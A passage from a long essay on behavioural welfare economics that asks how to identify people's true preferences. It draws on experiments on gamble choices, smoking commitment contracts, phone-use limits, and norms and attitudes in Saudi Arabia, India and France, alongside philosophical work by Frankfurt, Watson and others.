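Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble A offers a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble B only a 38% chance. Dominance therefore requires choosing A. But someone who chooses A has a 20% chance of winning nothing after passing up €30, and may pick B to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose B.

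The last stage also differed in that participants reviewed all their choices about a rule together, regardless of whether they had broken it or accepted it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if, at the end, the person had changed her gambles to fit the rule and accepted it, and intentional if she was still breaking the rule and did not accept it.

The study had 237 participants and four rules, which gave 948 cases to classify. In 59% of cases the participant never broke the rule, and another 16% were unclear. In the remaining 25%, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. About half the participants could be classified clearly as individuals. Of these, 24% broke no rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke them only on purpose.

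The results differed greatly by rule. The last column of the table includes only people who accepted the rule at the start.

| Rule | Accepted it at the start | Intentional share of clear violations | Intentional share among those who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

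The last column explains much of the disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who accepted a rule and then broke it. When Herweg and colleagues limited their data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Mistakes then significantly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance. For the other three rules, the difference could have been due to chance.

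The way the gambles looked on the screen mattered less. In another test, 112 people saw the same gambles in the plain format of the earlier experiment, which does not show what each gamble would have paid if chosen instead of the other. Nobody broke dominance, because the better gamble was now obvious. For the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of clear violations were still intentional. Herweg and colleagues did not separately test removing the reversed rules, changing the label or letting people review their choices together, so any of these could account for the rest of the disagreement.

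Which group to count depends on the question. Herweg and colleagues are right that an experimenter who wants to know how many people reject a principle should include those who rejected it from the beginning. But someone who never accepted branch independence cannot have made a mistake by her own standards when she broke it, so the criterion of consistency with accepted principles should be applied only to people who initially accepted the principle. Even in that group, every "intentional" violation belongs to someone who accepted a rule, saw how it applied to her choices and then dropped it.

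The word "intentional" may also overstate how deliberate some of the other violations were. In 71% of the intentional cases, the person rejected the rule at the start and again at the end. Someone who tired of the experiment and clicked through the last stage would give the same answers. The remaining 29% are better evidence of a considered rejection, because those people first accepted the rule and then actively withdrew their approval.

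### The reasoner inside Joe

Policymakers usually can't have people reconcile their own choices, so some economists try to work out how people would reconcile them. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose steering people towards options that make them better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this kind of reconstruction preference purification.

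Purification is plausible when everyone agrees on what counts as better. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers who struggle with the sums often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. In other cases, people's choices vary with the setting and there is no agreed standard for judging them. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. The time of day seems a poor reason to choose differently, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

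Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe these cases in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* and examine one method of purification in detail. Its designers imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but his answers violate expected utility theory. The method models his answers by giving each probability a psychological weight, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities.

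In the model's account of Allais's gambles, a rise from 99% to 100% in the chance of winning counts for more than a rise from 10% to 11%. Purification makes the two rises count equally, as if the person had misjudged the odds. But he had not misjudged them, since someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% chance will say 1% if you ask him how likely it is. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that a doctor may need a tidy model to act at all. They object only to the claim that the model uncovers preferences the patient already had.

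Their main example comes from the cafeteria in *Nudge*, where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently and the director has to decide where to put each dish. Suppose a customer called Joe takes the cream cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is. To find his true preference, the director is supposed to ask what Joe would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

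Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no formula that turns these facts into a single ranking. If neither option is better, all things considered, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front. He could act on that feeling without a reasoning error, and his choice would then depend on the display, as Joe's does.

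They conclude that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, ordinary psychology only interferes with choices that the inner agent would otherwise make consistently. But nobody has explained what mental process would give the inner agent complete and consistent preferences.

A defender of purification could point out that a cake's position is no reason to eat it. Hausman defines a preference as an overall comparison that covers everything the person considers relevant. If Joe agrees that the display is irrelevant, he cannot sensibly judge the cake to be better at the front of the counter and worse at the back. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept this, but reply that SuperReasoner judges neither option better and follows an inclination. Hausman's account allows this, since he denies that sound reasoning must always produce a ranking.

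DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports a fuller version of Hausman's example, in which Joe cares more about his health and appearance than about the pleasure of eating cake, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concludes that this Joe truly prefers the fruit. Infante and his co-authors answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he thinks it is a fair occasion for a treat. Anyone who says that Joe's judgement at the mirror reveals his real preference has to explain why that judgement counts for more.

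DesRoches explains how Joe's choice can be a mistake without assuming a perfect inner reasoner. Joe may have a lasting commitment to his health that moves him to act, that he believes he has good reason for and that he still approves of on reflection. He bases a plan for what to eat on this commitment. If he then takes the cake only because it is at the front, he makes a mistake in the sense that he departs from his own plan. Keeping to the plan raises problems of self-control, but the plan at least gives Joe a standard of his own. DesRoches acknowledges that this explanation will not cover every choice, since a customer who simply fancies something sweet and has no such commitment has no plan to depart from.

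Savage resembles the Joe who has a plan. He had built a theory on his axioms, wanted to use them to police his own decisions, and felt bound to take any conflict with them seriously, so it makes sense to call his choice of Gamble 4 a mistake by his own standards. Most people who choose Gamble 4 haven't committed themselves to the axioms in this way.

### What consistency can settle

Some philosophers and decision theorists hold that certain principles bind people whether or not they have committed to them. Their view, structural rationality, is that a person's attitudes must fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. Savage said that finding a circle in his preferences made him uncomfortable in much the same way as finding a contradiction in his beliefs. Hausman, following Broome, argues for transitivity along these lines. If preferring A to B means judging A to be better overall,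 then someone who judges A better than B and B better than C contradicts herself if she denies that A is better than C.

The sure-thing principle is harder to defend in this way. A woman who takes Gambles 1 and 4 might say that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than getting nothing in a lottery she would probably have lost anyway. If these are two different outcomes, the ticket table should not list both as $0, and her choices do not conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden draw on the economist Michael Bacharach's work on how people frame their choices to make a similar point about Joe, who may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options. Decision theory alone does not determine when two things count as the same. But if people could redescribe outcomes freely, no set of choices would break a principle. A defender of the sure-thing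 principle can fairly ask the woman whether she cares about the difference or has only come up with it to escape the argument.

Defenders of Savage's principle can also deny that experiments settle the matter. Students who keep making the same mistake in algebra do not refute algebra. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Savage would probably have kept his principle even if a majority rejected it, because he thought it had a claim to universality like that of a rule of logic. This position is coherent, but it changes the criterion for a mistake. If the principle applies to people even after they have considered and rejected it, violating it does not show that they made a mistake by their own standards.

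Even a principle that everyone accepted would not be enough to identify a true preference. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. She must change at least one of those choices to make her preferences transitive, but transitivity does not determine which. Similarly, if Joe decides that his lunch should no longer depend on the display, he would be equally consistent whether he resolved always to take the fruit or always to take the cake. If he had no earlier ranking of the two, either resolution would create a preference rather than reveal one.

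## Paying to be restrained: smoking and social media

Some people expect to break their own plans and arrange to be stopped. Joe could do this by handing a friend $20 to give away if Joe takes the cake. Economists call this a commitment contract. People who sign one usually know the relevant facts already, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why they say one thing and do another. A contract is also stronger evidence than a survey answer because it costs something. This evidence seems to favour the endorsement criterion, which counts only the preferences a person approves of on reflection.

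### A deposit against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract of this kind with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank employees approached smokers in the street and gave all of them a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking and some tips on quitting. They also offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker opened the account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and for six months could deposit money but not withdraw it. She then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back. If she failed or skipped the test, the bank gave her money to charity.

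Of the smokers who received the offer, almost three-quarters said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 83 (11%) signed. Those who signed deposited about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and two-thirds of them failed the test.

A year after the offer, the bank tested everyone it could find, with a day or two's notice and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group, in which about 9% to 15% passed. Both ranges reflect different assumptions about the people the bank could not test. The contract therefore seems to have helped a few people stay off cigarettes after it ended, although only 14 of the 29 who passed at six months passed again at twelve.

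Some of those who signed had misjudged themselves, since 74% had predicted they would soon quit and 35% passed the six-month test. But signing could also be a sensible gamble for someone who knew she might fail. Those who failed had deposited about $5.50 on average, compared with $22 for those who passed, and most of them had stopped paying in long before the deadline.

Ignorance of the risks does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Another 603 smokers received pocket-sized cards picturing the harm smoking does, such as a blackened lung, and the cards had no detectable effect. But this was a weak version of Brandt's test, in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts. A year later, only about 5% of the smokers interviewed were still using their card to resist cravings. The difference between the effects of the cards and the contract could also have been due to chance.

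The researchers interviewed three of the signers three years later. One man had signed because his wife had cancer and he wanted to save for her medicine, so his contract wasn't simply evidence that he wanted to be restrained. He had quit smoking, and believed he would eventually have quit without the bank. A woman who worked in a go-go bar had turned down customers' cigarettes for fear of losing her savings. She stayed off cigarettes for a year, then relapsed, and was smoking about 20 a day when interviewed.

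### Limits on a phone

Researchers can follow phone use more closely than smoking. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three co-authors paid Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. A typical participant asked for about $100, which suggests that people valued Facebook highly, yet those who deactivated their accounts used Facebook about a fifth less afterwards. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, which would make this a corrected belief, or the habit may have weakened, so that they now wanted Facebook less.

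In a later experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habits and self-control separately (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The participants were spending about two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these six apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using social media evidently makes people want to use it more later.

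Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, with changes taking effect only the next day. Nobody had to set a limit, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, though about half of that time went to other apps. When the researchers offered to buy the limits back, participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep them for three weeks. About 42% would not give up any money to keep them.

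With the limits, people reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them mindlessly less often. Their general well-being barely changed, which fits the small effects found in the deactivation studies. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief, reports that four weeks without Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05.

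### What the phone users knew

False beliefs explain little of this behaviour. Participants who had neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. People also understood the habit, predicting that the payments would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and that part of the reduction would last.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. People's forecasts of their own use are off by about an eighth of that amount, so correcting the forecasts would leave most of the gap between what people plan and what they do.

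However, a person's desires can be consistent even when her words and acts differ. A student might most want nobody to use Instagram, and least want to be the only one of her friends not on it. She can wish the app did not exist and still open it every day, without any weakness of will. Allcott and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors which suggests that many users are in this position. Users value the platforms when they consider leaving on their own, but the total effect on welfare is negative when it includes the harm to non-users. A time limit would not help this student, but an agreement among her friends might.

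The demand for limits is better evidence of conflict within one person. The student could stop using Instagram whenever she liked, so if she pays for a limit, she presumably expects to want more time on it later than she now wants to allow herself.

### Morning and evening

The model behind the 48-minute estimate treats temptation as an amount added to the value of phone use at the moment of choice. Beforehand, a person values *x* hours on her phone at *u*(*x*). When the time comes, she chooses as if those hours were worth *u*(*x*) + *γx*, where *γ* is the temptation added by each hour.

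Suppose that *u*(*x*) is 2*x* − 0.5*x*² dollars and *γ* is $1. The table shows how she values two and three hours on her phone, first in the morning and then in the evening.

| | Two hours | Three hours |
|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 4 − 2 = $2.00 | 6 − 4.5 = $1.50 |
| In the evening | 2 + 2 = $4.00 | 1.5 + 3 = $4.50 |

She plans in the morning to spend two hours but spends three in the evening. She would pay up to 50 cents in the morning for a two-hour limit and just as much in the evening to remove it.

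Habit makes the gap larger. In the model, past use builds up a stock *s*, which makes further use more attractive and changes from one period to the next by the rule

*s*(next period) = *ρ* × (*s* + *x*),

where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1. An extra hour this evening therefore raises the appeal of the phone tomorrow, and by a smaller amount the day after. This is why the estimated effect of self-control problems is 48 minutes, when the limits themselves cut use by 22.

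Calling *γ* temptation assumes that the woman's morning valuation is her true one. One could instead say that her real valuation is the evening one, 3*x* − 0.5*x*², and that every morning she subtracts $1 an hour out of guilt, or because she has forgotten how much she enjoys herself. Both descriptions predict the same plans, evening behavior and payments. So an observer can know both of her valuations and still not know which is her true preference, whereas the observer of the husband's bets could not separate his beliefs from his values.

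The choice of side has practical consequences. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and ordered them to pay $6 million. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use. The test is workable, but it assumes that the advance choice is the one to respect.

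### Consistent addicts and threats

Some economists deny that there are two sides. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addiction can be a consistent choice. Their addict knows that each cigarette will make the next one harder to refuse. She smokes because she expects the pleasure to outweigh the drawbacks, including being hooked. In the phone model, her *γ* is zero and she takes full account of the habit.

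Such a person would have no use for a limit on herself, because she always carries out her plans. Because she foresees the habit, she would also start cutting down as soon as she learned of a coming change in price, so that using less would be easier when the payments began. Allcott and colleagues tested this by announcing the payments three weeks ahead. Participants cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day during the wait, roughly 12% of what the model predicts for people who act on what they know about habit. Participants made most of this cut early in the wait, though it should have grown as the payments approached. The theory fits these people poorly as a group, but it may still describe some of the 42% who said they used their phones the right amount.

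A more sceptical reading is that people do what they want and only say they want something else. Beeminder, a company that sells commitment contracts, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes that some people "maintain the illusion they wish they were doing something else". On this view, smokers say they want to quit because others think better of a smoker who is trying to stop.

Signalling may explain some of the survey answers and even some of the contracts in Mindanao, where 12% of smokers signed when a bank employee would collect their deposits in person and only 4% when they had to go to a branch, though convenience could also explain the difference. Signalling is a poor explanation for why people give up money to keep a private limit on their own phones. A defender could reply that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves, so the buyer sincerely believes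 that she wants the limit. But a sincere wish that moves her to pay is a desire like any other, whatever purpose it serves.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, argues that a man who washes his hands compulsively would stop if someone held a gun to his head. Caplan concludes that the man was able to stop all along and was acting on an unusual preference. By the same argument, the bar worker in Mindanao could refuse cigarettes when her savings were at stake, so she smoked afterwards because she preferred to.

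When the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed Caplan's view online, one objection raised in the discussion was that a person with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint, yet nobody would infer that her foot was fine. Caplan could correctly answer that climbing hurts and she prefers to avoid the pain, but that doesn't tell us whether she wants to have a broken foot. Likewise, the bar worker may have preferred smoking to fighting her craving and still have preferred not to have the craving. A person's response to a serious enough threat shows what she is able to do, but not which of her desires she would keep.

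Alexander argued that the two camps largely agree about the facts. Both think one part of the mind produces what the drinker says and another part produces what he does. They differ only over which part to call real. Alexander sided with the conscious part because it can reason and has moral concerns. His choice doesn't settle the smoker's case, since a craving can be as conscious as the wish to be rid of it.

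### Willing and unwilling addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to choose between the two desires without asking which is conscious. In 1971 he pointed out that people have second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. He imagined two addicts who crave the same drug equally strongly. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than himself made him do it. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

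Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction supports the criterion of endorsement. Under this criterion, we reach different and plausible conclusions about the two addicts, although they behave identically. The criterion also works for the phone users. Two people might each spend three hours a day on social media, one content with that and the other among the 19% who said their phone made their life worse. A policy that cut everyone's use equally would help the second person but go against what the first wants.

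The criterion needs to specify exactly what a person endorses. Among the smokers who received the bank's offer, 18% wanted to stop now, 43% wanted to stop within a year and about 10% wanted to stop later than that. A man who wants to stop next year approves of becoming a non-smoker, but he may also approve of smoking today. If he holds both views every year until he dies, he will always have endorsed quitting without ever acting against what he endorsed for that day.

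### Why the higher desire should win

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. If the unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it, the second desire adds a competitor without showing which one reflects what he really wants. Asking whether he endorses his second-order desire doesn't settle this, because that endorsement would be a third-order desire that needs its own endorsement, and so on without end.

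Frankfurt replied that the series can stop at a point that isn't arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum, where someone who has gone over her figures and has no reason to doubt them may stop, even though she could always check again. Similarly, a person who is wholehearted about a desire, with no inclination to reopen the matter, has identified herself with it. This answers the worry about an endless series, but it helps less with people who are torn, which often includes those who pay for a limit because they expect to override their own plans.

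Watson preferred to base a desire's authority on what the person judges to be good. A mother who suddenly feels an urge to drown her screaming child sees nothing good in doing so, so the urge does not represent what she really wants. Smokers who think smoking is bad for them have the same kind of reason to disown their craving. Watson later acknowledged that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace something without judging it best. A man might think he ought to be writing, yet go fishing without any inner conflict.

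Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, draws on the philosopher Richard Holton to distinguish a person's intentions from her passing desires. He holds that her intentions show what she really wants because acting on them supports her autonomy. This is a better reason to favor the morning plan than its timing alone. A person forms an intention partly to settle in advance what she will do when she is tempted, so she has already taken the temptation into account. But she may have done so badly, for example by forgetting how tired she will be in the evenings she is planning.

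Endorsements can also have bad sources. A gay man raised to think homosexuality shameful may sincerely wish he did not desire men, and may pay for therapy to suppress the desire. The criterion implies that his desire for men is not his true preference, but many people would say he should be rid of the shame instead. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, believes this is wicked, and reproaches himself for being too weak to turn his friend in. The criterion implies that Huck's true preference is to betray Jim.

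Frankfurt could ask whether these people are wholehearted. Shame often leaves a person divided, and Huck soon gives up trying to do what he has been taught is right. But a thorough enough upbringing might leave no division. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin therefore added that an endorsement counts only if the person reached it without manipulation or other interference with her reflection. This excludes some of the worst cases, but it requires a way to tell interference from ordinary influence, since everyone learns what to be ashamed of from other people.

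The smokers were under pressure too. The man whose wife had cancer said that she and his friends used to nag him to stop, but also that nobody can quit for another person's sake. His endorsement continued after his wife had died and the contract had ended, which is a fair sign that it was his own. A researcher could look for the same sign in others by asking them again in private, once the people who wanted the change are no longer watching. This would detect a wish that someone had only professed to please others, but would miss one that came from shame she had internalized.

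### Paying to undo the restraint

Beeminder offers a short proof that a person's actions can differ from her preferences. People use commitment devices, so by revealed preference itself, their preferences don't match their actions. This refutes the view that everything a person does reveals a single consistent ranking. But it doesn't show that a smoker's commitment contract reveals her true preference and her lapse does not, because when she buys a cigarette she also pays for something she wants.

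People who buy restraint do not always want it. *Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, found that about half the people who took up contracts to go to the gym more also took up contracts to go less. Perhaps some of them were confused, or said yes to whatever the researchers offered. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency over time also reduced demand for the contracts. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting phone limits for 12 weeks, and that those who valued the limits more also tended to report more signs of addiction. This reply is convincing for phone limits, but signing an unfamiliar contract once is weaker evidence of a wish for restraint.

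Low demand is equally hard to interpret. Caplan takes the lack of interest in stickK, a website for commitment contracts, as support for his view that people are already doing what they want. But Laibson (2018) points out that people who are unaware of their self-control problems would not bind themselves unless they got something in return. For example, a smoker who is sure she will quit next month sees no reason to pay a bank to make her quit.

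Many people who set limits on their phone use later loosened them. Based on participants' earlier use, the limits should have cut phone use by 53 minutes a day. They cut it by 22, mainly because people overrode them. The researchers had randomly assigned whether participants could extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Allcott and colleagues explain that the delays reduce temptation. A person is less tempted when she decides whether to use an app some minutes from now than when she can open it immediately, so her decision should be closer to what she prefers overall. If she no longer wants the app after two minutes, the wish was momentary. If she still wants it after 20, she may have a reason she didn't allow for when she set her limit, such as a friend in trouble who is messaging her on Instagram. In that case, lifting the limit corrects a bad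 plan. A delay is therefore more informative than a payment, which shows only how strong the desire is while it lasts.

Waiting helps less when the desire lasts as long as the restraint. Ostapiuk recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's description of a film scene in which Captain Ahab's crew hold him down to cauterise the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to, but is later glad to be alive. Schelling noticed that Ahab is no longer in pain when he gives thanks, and concluded that he himself did not know whether survival was worth an hour of agony. A former smoker's gratitude is open to the same doubt, because she no longer feels the discomfort of quitting. So is a current smoker's relief when she gives up trying to quit, since the illness may be decades away.

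The bar worker kept to her contract and recovered her money, but later went back to smoking. When the interviewer asked whether she would sign again, she wasn't sure. She was tentatively planning to quit within the year, but said there were "so many temptations". Neither her earlier success nor her relapse shows what she had wanted all along. She may not yet have had a settled preference, and if so, the criterion of endorsement cannot be used to judge whether smoking again would go against her true preferences.

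## Correcting facts and reshaping attitudes: Saudi Arabia, India and France

A person may approve of her own preferences only because of what other people have led her to believe or taught her to want. Experiments in Saudi Arabia, India and France show this kind of influence, and the researchers in each measured people's beliefs separately from their attitudes or choices. The results also help to test the criterion of formation history, under which a preference is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way.

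### What the neighbours think

By custom, Saudi husbands usually make the final decision on whether their wives take jobs. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, suspected that many husbands were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged what other men thought about it. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

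The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Among the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. The increase came from men who had not overestimated their neighbours' support, whose sign-up rate was 21% without the figure and 34% with it. Among those who had guessed too high, the rate was 31% without the figure and 28% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

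Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 6% and 1%. For employment outside the home, they were 9% and 7%, a difference too small to mean much.

Invented numbers can show how the correction could work. Suppose a man thinks his wife's job would be worth 3 to him, and that disapproval would subtract from that value 10 times the share of his neighbours who object. If he thinks 37% object, as the average guess implies, signing her up is worth 3 − 3.7 = −0.7. When he learns that only 13% object, it is worth 3 − 1.3 = 1.7. This corrects a belief, as in the petrol example, even though the belief is about other people's opinions.

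The news might instead have changed the men's own opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask about those opinions again, so they cannot rule this out. But the effect was the same size among men who had supported women's work from the start and so had no need to change their minds. Among the only 65 men who had opposed it, those given the news signed up about twice as often as the rest, but with so few men the difference could be chance. Even if it was real, they may have kept their opinion and learned that fewer people shared it than they had thought.

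These sign-ups show what the husbands preferred, but nobody asked the wives. In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%. Many of these women may have already wanted the better-paid job but feared what people would think.

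People can also support a woman's right to work while having doubts about the results. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a university in Riyadh, found much the same underestimation of support for women's work, but a markedly different pattern when the questions were about how that work affects the family. A husband could therefore accurately judge his neighbours' views on the right to work and still misjudge, or share, their worries about children.

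### Twenty hours of discussion

In the north Indian state of Haryana, a human rights organisation called Breakthrough tried to change the attitudes themselves. Its staff visited secondary schools about every three weeks for two and a half school years and taught a series of 27 45-minute classes on gender equality. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022) evaluated the programme in 314 government schools. They randomly assigned 150 of them to receive the programme and surveyed about 14,000 pupils, who were around 12 years old at the start.

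A few months after the classes ended, pupils answered 17 questions, such as whether women should work outside the home. In schools without the programme, 35.4% of the answers opposed equality, compared with 29.9% in schools with it. The classes therefore converted (35.4 − 29.9) / 35.4, or about 16%, of the views they were meant to change. Two years later, the overall effect on attitudes was nearly as large.

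Pupils also reported behaving differently. Boys said they did more housework, although girls did not say they did less. The evidence that doesn't rely on pupils' own reports is weaker. Girls from the programme were about 3 percentage points more likely to apply for a college scholarship, and pupils were not clearly more likely to sign a public petition against dowry. Some pupils may only have learned which answers adults liked. Dhar and colleagues had tested pupils beforehand for a tendency to flatter themselves, for example by asking whether they were never irritated when people asked them for favours. The effect on attitudes was about as large among pupils who rarely gave self-flattering answers. This is reassuring, but pupils who answered those questions honestly might still have repeated what they learned in class.

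Dhar and colleagues divide the programme's aims into factual beliefs, skills and preferences, by which they mean moral views. The classes taught, for example, that children do better when their mothers are more educated. A boy who already wants his future children to do well then has a reason to educate his daughters, and if he acts on it, he does so because he has corrected a belief. The classes also presented equal schooling as a human right. Dhar and colleagues expected this message to make a boy unhappy to see his sister denied the chance he has had, which would be a new basic preference. Practice in public speaking or in negotiating with parents mainly changes a girl's skills.

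Many classes mixed these elements. In one, pupils listed who did which chores at home and saw that women and girls did most of them. The teacher then asked why, and whether it was fair. The list was factual, and most of the pupils could have written it before the class. The effect of the question about fairness is harder to classify. A boy might already have believed in sharing work fairly but never applied this to chores at home, in which case he resembles Savage, who revised a choice to fit a principle he accepted. Or the discussion might have made him care about sharing work fairly for the first time.

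The trial did not test the parts of the programme separately, but some of its results suggest that facts were not the main influence. Boys became no more aware of discrimination against women, which most pupils already recognised, yet their attitudes changed at least as much as girls' did. Girls' support for women's employment rose by 8 percentage points, although they did not come to see their community as more supportive. Their views therefore can't have changed in the same way as those of the men in Riyadh. Boys did come to see the community as more supportive, so their views may have changed partly in that way. Pupils may also have learned facts that the surveys did not cover. Still, Dhar and colleagues seem right to describe the programme mainly as an attempt to change preferences.

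An eight-year follow-up, *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, surveyed the participants when they were 20 on average. The effect on their attitudes had shrunk but not disappeared, and the young women reported more personal autonomy. The programme had no effect on their education, employment or age at marriage. Parents, husbands and employers may still have controlled those decisions, or the new attitudes may have been too weak to change them.

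### When the facts change and the vote does not

Accurate information changed what people did in Riyadh, but French voters accepted a correction and still kept the political preference that the false information had encouraged. In March 2017, a month before the first round of the presidential election, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues surveyed 2,480 people online in five regions where the far right was strong (*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, 2020).

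They randomly divided these voters into four groups. The first read statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. She said, for example, that 99% of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men, and argued that men who leave their families behind are looking for money, not fleeing persecution. The second group read the same statements followed by official figures showing that 58% of those who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015 were men, 17% women and 25% children. The third read only the figures, and the fourth, a control group, read nothing. The table gives the control group's results and how far each of the other groups differed from them, in percentage points.

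| | Control group | Le Pen's claims | Claims and correction | Official figures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to vote for Le Pen | 37% | +5 | +5 | +3 |
| Knows the share of men among refugees | 16% | −2 | +31 | +44 |
| Knows the share of immigrants who work | 8% | −1 | +26 | +38 |
| Thinks refugees come for economic reasons | 32% | +13 | +7 | +2 |
| Agrees with Le Pen on immigration | 53% | +5 | +4 | +2 |

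The voters clearly believed the official sources over Le Pen, but the correction did not reduce her gain in support. The results on voting are less certain than those on knowledge, because they are statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for how people voted in 2012. The 3-point rise among those who read only official figures could be due to chance.

Barrera and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by attention. Reading anything about immigration made the issue more prominent to voters, and Le Pen was the candidate most closely associated with it. A correction therefore removed a false belief that helped her but also drew attention to her main subject.

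Suppose a voter rates Le Pen relative to her rivals at +4 on immigration and −1.5 on everything else, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Her total is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.4, so he votes for someone else. He then reads her claims and the correction. The true figures lower her score on immigration to +3, but thinking about the subject raises its weight to 0.4. Her total is now 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.3, so he votes for her. If the weight had stayed at 0.2, the correction would have lowered her total to −0.6.

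The best evidence for this account comes from the 63% of voters who initially overestimated unemployment among immigrants. Among them, the official figures alone raised support for Le Pen by about 5 points, although the text never mentioned her and the result is only marginally significant. Her statements might also have made her seem more moderate than her father, the party's previous leader. Barrera and colleagues accept that this may have helped her, but it cannot explain why official statistics alone would increase her support. They also concede that they did not design the experiment to separate such explanations.

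A false belief may account for some of the remaining support. Voters who read both the claims and the correction were still 7 points more likely than the control group to think refugees came for economic reasons. The official figures refuted Le Pen's evidence for that conclusion but removed only about half of its effect.

To the extent that attention explains the result, more facts would not reverse it, because a voter who gives immigration more weight has not made a factual mistake. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, cite the French experiment as better described by changing preferences than by changing beliefs. In their model, a person has a fixed ranking of combinations of attributes, and her preferences change when she starts or stops treating an attribute as relevant. For example, an employer who notices that she has been favouring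 men can decide to stop treating gender as relevant. Under the model, she cannot start treating it as relevant again unless another attribute has become relevant or irrelevant in the meantime, so some sequences of choices would refute the model.

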